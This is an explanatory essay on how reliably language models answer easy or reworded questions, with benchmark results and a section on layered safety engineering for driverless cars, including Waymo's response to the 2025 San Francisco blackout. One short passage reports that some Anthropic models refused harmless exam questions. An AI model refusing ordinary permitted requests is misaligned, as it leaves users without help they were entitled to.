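Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether 2,400 edited questions of the riskiest kinds had lost anything needed for the answer, and it judged that only five had. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. In the faulty questions, an edit had damaged a crucial phrase, for example by splitting "greater than". So few faulty questions can't explain losses of several points. But a question can keep all its information and still become harder to read. People would probably also slow down and make some extra mistakes,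 though the researchers report no human scores on the edited questions.

Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell from 47.6% to 1.8% after edits to words and spacing. The model copied the errors into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run. This matters to anyone who needs working code, but it is weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

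### Do the edits change which model is best?

Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit. The order changed in 63% of cases. Adding quotation marks or blank lines changed the order most, and adding spaces around punctuation changed it least. The comparison did not include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

The figure of 63% counts any change of order, even between models that were nearly tied. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were less than 2 points apart on average, so a slight difference in how they handle an edit is enough to swap them. Rankings are much steadier over a wider range of models. Faghih and colleagues tested about 20 models on each of six benchmarks, and the order hardly changed when they replaced accuracy on the original questions with average accuracy over many rewordings. A benchmark can therefore separate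 strong models from weak ones quite reliably, but a lead of a point or two may depend on how the questions are worded.

### Questions a model gets right in every wording

Average accuracy over many wordings still doesn't show whether a user can count on a particular answer. Faghih and colleagues therefore looked at each question separately. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword the questions, then used other models to discard any rewording that did not ask the same thing. A typical GSM8K or MMLU question ended up with seven wordings, including the original. For each question they calculated

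accessibility = wordings answered correctly / wordings tried

A model's accessibility profile is the spread of these values over a whole benchmark. At one end are the questions with a value of 1, which the model got right in every wording. Counting every question with a value above 0 gives the share it got right in at least one. Accuracy on the original wording always lies between these two shares. The figures below are medians over 18 to 21 models, so the last column is not exactly the difference between the others:

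| Benchmark | Right in every wording (%) | Right in the original (%) | Right in at least one (%) | Depends on the wording (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 58.2 | 74.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 46.1 | 70.6 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5 | 49.3 | 76.6 | 55.0 |

A typical model in this group scores 94% on GSM8K but answers only 78% of the questions correctly in every wording. The gap is wider on MMLU, where the figures are 71% and 46%. For about 11% of MMLU questions, the model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most of the other wordings. Someone who studied only the model's errors on the original wording would draw the wrong conclusion about those questions.

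Answering all seven wordings correctly is a demanding standard, though. If a model got 93.8% of all wordings right and its errors fell at random, it would get all seven right on only 64% of questions. The actual share is higher because errors bunch together on certain questions. The share also depends on how many wordings the researchers try, since an extra wording can lower it but never raise it.

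Some uses need a model to answer a question correctly in only one wording, and others need it to be right in every wording. Two models could each be right half the time, the first by getting half of the questions right in every wording and the rest in none, and the second by getting every question right in half of its wordings. If a user can try five random wordings and recognise a correct answer, the first model will succeed on 50% of questions and the second on 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If all five answers have to be right, the first will still succeed on 50%, but the second on only 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

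Real models differ in the same way, though less dramatically. GPT-5.4 Mini and the very small Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average over all wordings on BFCL. With five wordings, GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five attempts had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when one was enough. In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, one model did better when every attempt had to succeed and the other did better when one was enough. A programmer whose tests catch bad code can use the less consistent model, but a company that passes answers straight to another program needs the more consistent one.

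### Is it the wording or just chance?

Faghih and colleagues also separated the effect of wording from chance, which isn't possible with the single runs in *Brittlebench*. They gave four models each question in seven wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. They could then compare pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings.

In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers disagreed more often when the wording changed than when the same wording was repeated. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, where it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so there was almost no room for its answers to vary between right and wrong. Wording therefore has an effect of its own, but chance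 can account for a sizeable part of the disagreement measured in a single run.

Chance also affects the profiles. When Faghih and colleagues reran GSM8K without random word choice, the accessibility of between 5.5% and 11.6% of questions changed, depending on the model. Some of the 20% of GSM8K questions that seemed to depend on the wording may therefore have depended on small differences between runs.

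Faulty rewordings are another possible cause. Human checkers agreed that 97.7% of the GSM8K rewordings they saw asked the same thing as the original. A typical question has six rewordings, so if the other 2.3% are spread evenly, about one question in eight has at least one disputed rewording. A disputed rewording may still have the same answer, so this doesn't overturn the result, but the true share of GSM8K questions that depend on the wording could be well below 20%.

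Everyday edits, like gibberish, can change many answers without changing average accuracy. In a test with *perturber* (2026), a program for making such edits, replacing words with others that people often confuse with them barely changed any model's accuracy, but it changed about 50 of each model's answers. Claude Opus 4.5's near-zero average loss from rewording therefore doesn't prove that its individual answers stayed the same.

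### Newer models and longer reasoning

Most of these results come from models that weren't using extended reasoning, which people now routinely use for difficult questions. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the task. Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning mode in six sizes of Qwen3. On GSM8K, the average share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording rose from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, that share fell from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3 points. Qwen3 8B became more accurate on MMLU, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell.

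Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step through questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces. This made it more accurate overall but barely more robust. The edits lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning. Reasoning had improved models' robustness to pages of gibberish much more, possibly because gibberish leaves the question intact, whereas a typo can cause errors from the first step of the reasoning.

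Rewording a question can still make GPT-5 answer it wrong if the new wording is chosen to cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a small model to write paraphrases that expose errors. Among the simple factual questions GPT-5 first answered correctly, it got 9.8% wrong after one such paraphrase and 25.3% wrong after at least one of five. On TruthfulQA the figures were 4.5% and 11.9%. Ordinary users don't search for wordings that cause mistakes, so they would probably see lower rates.

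The most recent typo test includes GPT-5.4. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in a tenth of the words, a more realistic amount than in *Brittlebench*. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. These are GPT-5.4's average scores on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks:

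| GPT-5.4 setting | No typos (%) | Wrong key (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| High reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

High reasoning made no difference on clean questions and seems to have made typos more harmful. With 400 questions in all, the gap between 81.5% and 75.8% is only about two standard errors, so it could partly be luck. But there is no sign that reasoning protected the model against typos, and losing 9 points or more from one wrong key in every ten words is a large drop for a model this capable.

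Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from typos to the way they break familiar words into odd tokens. In four smaller models, fillers such as "um" and "you know" made questions longer but did little harm, which suggests that length isn't the problem. Their more careful comparison supports the token explanation less clearly. Llama 3.1 8B got 69.4% of 500 GSM8K questions right without edits, 66.2% with neutral extra words, 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. Swapped letters produced as many odd tokens as wrong-key typos, but lowered accuracy less than the neutral words did.

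Typos may also have made some of the questions impossible to answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers were central to the failures on GSM8K. A reader can easily correct "porblem", but can't tell from the question that a typo has turned 15 into 16. Romanou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping typos out of equations and other mathematical expressions.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models named in any of these tests, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The first edit to try on the newer models would be to add a few typos to the words and leave the numbers unchanged.

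## How often do the best current models fail easy questions?

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests the successors of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions that most people find easy. The top five models get between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. Their average falls to 85.8% when a model must answer four related questions correctly four times each. Misreading a picture accounts for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models tested, so error rates for text and images should be reported separately.

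### Seeds and families

Kelly and colleagues collected posts on X and Reddit in which people shared silly mistakes by new models, then added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams. They sorted the resulting 500 trial questions into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order, and wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, answerable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. It also qualified only if at least one model on their test panel answered it incorrectly.

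Each seed then became the first question in a family of four. The neon sign question, for example, belongs to a family whose seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. Each variant has its own picture and asks for the colours of the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. Unlike the reworded questions in *Brittlebench*, these questions have different answers, but a model that has the skill should get all four right. The final exam has 136 families, of which 57 contain only text and 79 include images.

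Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main scores come from the highest reasoning setting that Kelly and colleagues tried for each model. An older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers, and Google's models also drew most of the pictures. Both could have favored Google's models, but OpenAI's models still took the top two places.

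### Right once or right every time

Suppose a model has the same chance p of being right on every attempt, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance that all k answers are right is

pass^k = pᵏ

For a model that is right 98% of the time, pass@4 is almost 100% and pass^4 is 92%. The chance of 16 right answers in a row is 72%. To raise that to 99%, the model would have to be right 99.94% of the time.

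Real errors may not be independent, so Kelly and colleagues calculate pass^4 from the six recorded attempts at each question. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. If one attempt was wrong, 5 of those 15 sets exclude it, so pass^4 for that question is 33%, even though the model was right 83% of the time. To score a family, they multiply the pass^4 values of its four questions, which gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. One wrong answer in the family's 24 recorded attempts therefore lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

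The family version of pass@4 requires only one right answer in 16, and every model scored at least 98.5% on it. This supports the view that models have the skills but use them unreliably. However, the standard is easy to meet, because a model with 16 tries can sometimes get a small number or a one-word answer right by luck.

The next table compares the measured scores with what independent errors would give. The second column of figures is the single-attempt score to the 16th power. The third starts from the share of questions that a model gets right four times out of four, and assumes only that the four questions in a family are unrelated:

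| Model | One attempt (%) | All 16 right, if attempts were independent (%) | All 16 right, if questions were independent (%) | All 16 right, measured (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 90 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 84 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 84 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 81 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 77 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 34 | 70 | 73.7 |
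| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 0.2 | 8 | 18.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4%, far above the 70% that independent attempts would give, because it nearly always gets a particular question right every time or wrong every time. It gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times. Its chance of getting everything right therefore depends almost entirely on the number of different questions. For four questions, that chance is about 0.978⁴, or 91%, close to the measured score.

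Most of the drop from 98% to 92% is therefore simple multiplication. The small difference between the last two columns for the leading models is more informative. If a model could not match colours to letters, it would fail all four questions in that family, and its failures would bunch together. But among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model got the other three right on all six attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's failures bunch together more, which suggests that this small model lacks some of the skills.

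When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, asking it again rarely produces a right answer. Retrying helps weaker models more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, gets 84% of questions right at least once in four attempts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

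Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. This family had passed a manual check for ambiguity and consistent logic, which makes a faulty answer key a less likely explanation. The questions affected by gibberish, however, differed from model to model.

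### Text and images

On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. On families with images, they did so 64% to 89% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest drop, from about 97% on text to 89% on images. Gemini 4 Hydrogen did almost as well on text, at about 95%, but scored only about 50% on images, a gap that a single combined score would hide.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on 57 families of text questions, so its shortfall is equivalent to less than two families. That is too little to identify any type of text question that is still hard for it.

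These figures depend on the reasoning setting. Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with little reasoning, and the effect was very different for pictures and for symbols. The maths and symbols category below is mostly text, and the vision category consists entirely of image questions. The figures are again the share of families with all 16 answers right:

| Model | Maths and symbols, low reasoning (%) | Maths and symbols, high reasoning (%) | Vision, low reasoning (%) | Vision, high reasoning (%) |
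|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

With little reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra was completely reliable on only 57% of the maths and symbols families. It needed an average of about 200 tokens of reasoning per question to reach 98%, so reliability on this kind of text takes little computation. But people who leave a chatbot on its fastest setting may not get that reliability.

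Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. Errors about a position, direction or path in a picture made up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%. Many of the miscounts were close to the right number. The models repeatedly miscounted objects that overlapped or were partly hidden, such as keys bunched on a ring. Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

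Visual errors account for 73% of the total, but 58% of the questions include an image, so image questions would produce most of the errors even if they were no harder than text questions. Judging by these shares, an image question produced on average roughly twice as many wrong answers as a text question, or slightly more.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of those 132 errors, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

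A few of the failures that Kelly and colleagues counted were refusals by Anthropic's models to answer harmless questions. If they had counted refusals and answers cut off by a length limit as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have got all 16 right in 67.4% of families instead of 63.0%.

### How well do people do?

Four people answered each seed question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the seeds in the final exam, they typically took about a minute per answer and got 90.8% right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single attempt.

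This is a surprisingly good result for the models, because the selection of questions favoured the people. Kelly and colleagues chose questions to make models fail, then threw out every seed that fewer than three of the four people had solved. Before that, the people scored only 80.3%.

Nobody tested people on whole families. If a person were right 90.8% of the time and made independent errors, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 21%, lower than for 17 of the 18 models. Human errors, like the models' errors, are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, comparing the models with a person who never makes mistakes is unfair.

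People and models also struggle with different things. On the full set of candidate seeds, people did worst on maths and symbols (76%) and best on vision (84%). The 18 models got 98% of the final seeds right in maths and symbols, and 83% in vision. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. On another question, three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Someone who judges a model by what people find easy will therefore underestimate it on maths and symbols and overestimate it on vision.

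### Why these are not everyday failure rates

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on this exam, but it probably fails far fewer than 2.2% of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. If they had to write ten easy questions to find each one they kept, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have answered the other nine correctly, its failure rate over all ten would be 0.22%. If they had to write a hundred, it would be 0.02%.

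The same selection affects comparisons with older models. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on a single attempt, but it was on the panel used to help choose the questions, so some were included because GPT-5.5 failed them. Claude Opus 5 is a fairer comparison because it wasn't on the panel. It scored 81.3%, compared with 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Walking to the car wash

The car wash question spread online in February 2026. In the original version the car wash is 50 metres away, and most chatbots recommended walking.

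The most widely cited figures come from Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wunderlich wrote it for Opper, a company that sells access to models and has an interest in showing that they need help. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On one run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

| Right answers in ten runs | Models |
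|---|---:|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The average hardly changed when the test was repeated, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The models were right in 21% of the single runs and in 106 of the 530 later ones, or 20%. The later runs did show which models had been lucky the first time. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, first answered correctly, arguing that walking pollutes more because walkers need food. It then gave much the same argument ten times but chose "walk" every time.

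Ten runs are also too few to prove that a model is reliable. A model that is right ten times out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time, by the same method as the rule of three.

The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares them with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. But the two numbers measure different things, because each person answered only once. We can't tell from the poll whether 71.5% of people would always be right or whether most people would sometimes be wrong. The poll does show that many people get the question wrong when they answer quickly.

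Li and colleagues tested the same weakness in seven open-weight models, using six wordings each of questions about the car wash, a petrol station and a tyre shop. Six of the models chose correctly in only 9 of 108 cases. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in 16 of 18, although it had been right only once in Wunderlich's ten runs. The two tests used different wordings and different ways of reading off the answer, so one setup isn't enough to establish what a model has learned about car washes.

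Ten models, in versions from July 2026, answered questions about 100 checked scenarios. They did worst when something had to be physically present, taking the necessary option 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other hidden requirements. GPT-5.4 took it 47% of the time. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average. The problem therefore persisted after the original question became famous, at least in models of that generation.

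The surrounding instructions also affect how often a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right in 100 out of 100 attempts with a short prompt that made it set out its reasoning, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). When the same prompt was part of the longer instructions of a working product, the model was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with another. A company could easily miss this problem if it tests a fix separately from the rest of its instructions.

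### Other traps in text

For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for plans that can't work, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests include prices, distances and times, which can lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%.

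These scores are very poor partly because Wu and colleagues rewrote many requests specifically to make a strong model fall for them. They also count a response as a failure if the model notices the problem but helps with the plan anyway, which some users might want. Claude Opus 4.7 still went along with 31.1% of requests without raising any objection, and GPT-5.5 with 32.4%, which are high rates for requests that make no sense.

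A newer model has nearly caught up with people on another set of trick questions. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice text questions about everyday situations. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and nine people averaged 83.7%. With so few questions and people, the 1.8-point difference could easily be luck.

### Counting a row of letters

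Some tasks are easy when short and become hard only because of their length. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), asked 126 versions of language models to count the letters in rows such as "a, a, a, a" without using tools. The commas keep the letters from merging into longer tokens, so tokenization is less likely to explain errors here than with "strawberry".

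The test starts with 16 rows of random length, centred on 32 letters. If the model's average error is below 5% of that central length, the rows get longer. Otherwise, the test searches for the longest length the model can handle. Every model's limit was far below the amount of text its maker says it can read, though newer models often had higher limits.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted letters exactly up to a certain length, then jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, made its first error at 27 letters. Soon it was answering 60, and later 100, regardless of the length. Across all the models, 501 of 9,797 replies contained no valid number.

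Reasoning versions of the models often used several times as many tokens for little gain, and some did worse. A harder task required models to count the records in which a keyword matched the innermost word of a nested list. The best model could count up to 416 matches.

Dai and Fan go too far in concluding that all language models are incapable of basic counting. Few people could count 2,000 identical letters by eye without losing their place, and a model that is allowed to run code can count them exactly. The instructions also asked for a single number, so a model could not say it had lost count. But the sudden jump is a practical problem, because a user who checks a model on short lists will get no warning of what happens on longer ones. The study dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, whose limits may be higher.

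### Are simple errors a thing of the past?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about using AI, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of the newest models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He thinks the remaining weaknesses are mostly in taste and judgement.

The best example is a website that Claude Fable 5.2 built to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It didn't notice any of these problems until Mollick pointed them out, though it could then fix each one in minutes.

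The same model, Claude Fable 5.2, still made simple errors on Kelly and colleagues' exam, where it failed 6.6% of attempts, mostly by giving wrong answers. This can be consistent with Mollick's account, which describes a few large projects by one experienced user. Errors that appear only when researchers search for them may never come up in such projects. Claude Fable 5.2 also had other agents check the website's wording and facts, whereas each exam question allowed only one reply. Checking can catch an occasional slip but is less likely to catch an error the model makes every time.

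Models have improved quickly on image questions from one version to the next, even though extra reasoning helps little with them. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 30.5% of the vision families, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 62.4%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the share rose from 73.9% to 90.2% on vision, and from 92.5% to 98.3% on maths and symbols.

GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the exam's reasoning and language questions, which cover things like common sense, implied meaning and events that never happened. Both scored 88.9%, equivalent to 16 of the 18 families, and no other model scored higher. With so few families, the exam could have missed a real improvement of several points.

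## How is driving engineered and tested for rare events?

Even the best language models still get some easy questions wrong. Road engineers assume that even the best drivers will also make simple mistakes, and they build in several layers of protection so that one mistake seldom causes a death. Driverless cars rely on those layers too, and their makers add others.

### Roads built for people who make mistakes

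Much of this protection is so familiar that drivers hardly notice it. A stop sign in the United States has eight sides, so a driver can recognise it even when snow covers the word. Posts that snap on impact reduce the chance that people die when their car leaves the road. New drivers must pass a test. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea behind the Safe System approach, which is that drivers will inevitably make mistakes, so the whole transport system should keep those mistakes from being fatal.

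Crash records let researchers study causes that no single driver could work out from experience. The AAA Foundation, a US road safety group, used records of 152,174 fatal crashes from 2017 to 2021 to estimate that 17.6% of all fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver. *Tackling the Road Safety Crisis* (2024), by an expert committee of the National Academies, treats road safety as a product of the road, the vehicle and people's behaviour, as well as the processes behind safety work.

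Traffic law includes rules for some rare events. When a power cut darkens a traffic signal, drivers are supposed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* (O'Kane, 2025) notes that Waymo's driverless taxis follow the same rule. Drivers and car designers can therefore know what to do at a dark signal even if they have never encountered one.

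### The layers in a driverless car

A driverless car's designers first decide the conditions in which it may drive, which can include the roads, the weather and the time of day. These limits are called its operational design domain. If the cars can't handle snow, the company can exclude snow and keep them parked when it falls. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo uses these limits to control risk, for example by deciding whether cars running a new software release may drive in denser fog. Power cuts are harder to exclude because traffic lights can go dark when the cars are already on the road.

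Another layer is redundancy, which means having more than one of any system that must not fail. Waymo orders its vehicles with duplicate braking and steering mechanisms, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). If each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 trips, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same trip only once in 10 billion trips. This calculation doesn't hold if a single event can disable both.

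The sensors overlap too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes how cameras read signs and the colours of lights, lidar measures shapes with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. The car also has a detailed map, which can show that a junction normally has a working traffic light when the cameras find none lit.

A self-driving car that can't continue should enter a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. A stopped car is unlikely to hurt its passengers, but it can block an ambulance. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which stopping caused trouble. In many of them, emergency workers had to contact the company's remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand.

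The last layer is help from a remote person. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines remote assistance as information or advice for a driverless car in a situation it cannot manage. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the car's own system still does the driving and only follows the advice. In teleoperation, the remote person drives the car. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but don't drive them.

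### An evening without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The designers had foreseen dark signals, and the cars usually treated them as four-way stops. But sometimes the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

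According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There was no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, the answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. That count includes cars stuck in traffic, so it overstates the problem with dark signals. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves fewer than 64 that people had to retrieve. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand.

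Such a queue can grow quickly. In an invented example, ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 20 requests a minute. They normally get 10 a minute, so few cars wait long. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, and after 15 minutes 150 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

A small team of remote staff is enough if cars need help at different times and for different reasons. In a power cut, many cars need help at once for the same reason, so the layers of protection are no longer independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests for help. Some of the driverless taxis were also blocking one another, according to a comment from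 Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests.

### Failures with nothing broken

Nothing in the cars had broken in San Francisco. Engineers have separate standards for parts that break and for parts that work but aren't good enough. The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a dead camera. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers "functional insufficiencies", which are mainly of two kinds. The specification may be insufficient, for example because nobody decided what the car should do at an unlit traffic light. Or the performance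 may be insufficient, for example because the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat even though the camera works.

Most edge cases belong under ISO 21448. The waiting cars in San Francisco would probably count as insufficient specification, since they did what the designers intended but the design didn't suit a large fleet in a large power cut. The standard also covers remote assistance when it can lead to hazards, as its Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, states.

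### The argument that a car is safe enough

To show a regulator that its precautions are sufficient, a company can write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research, sets out this approach for driverless vehicles. It requires companies to state their safety goals and show with evidence that they meet them, but it doesn't prescribe a design.

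"Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, since every car journey carries some risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sorts Waymo's hazards into three groups. They come from the car's construction (such as a blind spot between sensors), its driving (such as passing too close to a cyclist), or the running of the service (such as an intruder getting into a car).

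Engineers then trace how a hazard leads to harm, because each step gives them a chance to intervene. For example, a power cut could darken a traffic signal and cause a car to stop there for a long time. The stop is harmful only if someone is exposed to it, such as a patient in an ambulance behind the car, and nobody clears the way in time. Engineers could therefore make the stop less likely, make the car wait where it obstructs less, or speed up the response.

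Suppose a company claims that its cars can cross intersections where the traffic lights have lost power without unreasonable risk. It could support this with simulated crossings and records from real ones. If the cars sometimes request help, the company also has to show that remote staff answer promptly. Evidence from small power cuts doesn't show that they would do so in a large one. Writing the argument down makes this gap easier to find if someone looks for it.

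Critics worry that companies write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made and leave out unfavourable evidence, a danger Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case don't run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and its remote assistance against industry standards. A month later, the power cut exposed a weakness in remote assistance, so passing such an audit doesn't prove that a programme can cope with a sudden surge.

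### Approving a new release

Waymo judges each major software release by twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues published in 2025. Several of them deal directly with rare events:

- In simulated conflicts that other road users start, the software has to avoid collisions well enough compared with a model of a sober, attentive human driver.
- The predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, is compared with a human rate.
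- Testers keep track of how often they discover new kinds of scenario that could cause serious injury. If new ones keep turning up, the list is still far from complete.
- The predicted rates of improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles have to meet set targets, which depend partly on the size of the fleet.

Waymo had the last of these criteria in place before the power cut, so it had already recognised that a stopped car can be a problem. Outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are because the paper doesn't include the targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry hasn't agreed on how a company should show it is ready.

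A board of senior executives weighs all the criteria together when deciding whether to approve a release, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block one. The board also decides how quickly the release spreads through the fleet and how many miles the cars may drive with it.

The mileage cap limits the harm from a flaw that testing missed. If a flaw injures someone once in a million miles on average, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the chance of any injury from it to about 10%. There is then about a 90% chance that the flaw will injure no one before the company lifts the cap, so the company has to look for near misses and odd behaviour as well as injuries.

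### A learned driver with separate checks

Waymo's current cars learn most of their driving from data, much as language models learn from text. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large model, trained on driving data, that is the basis for three others, called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic.

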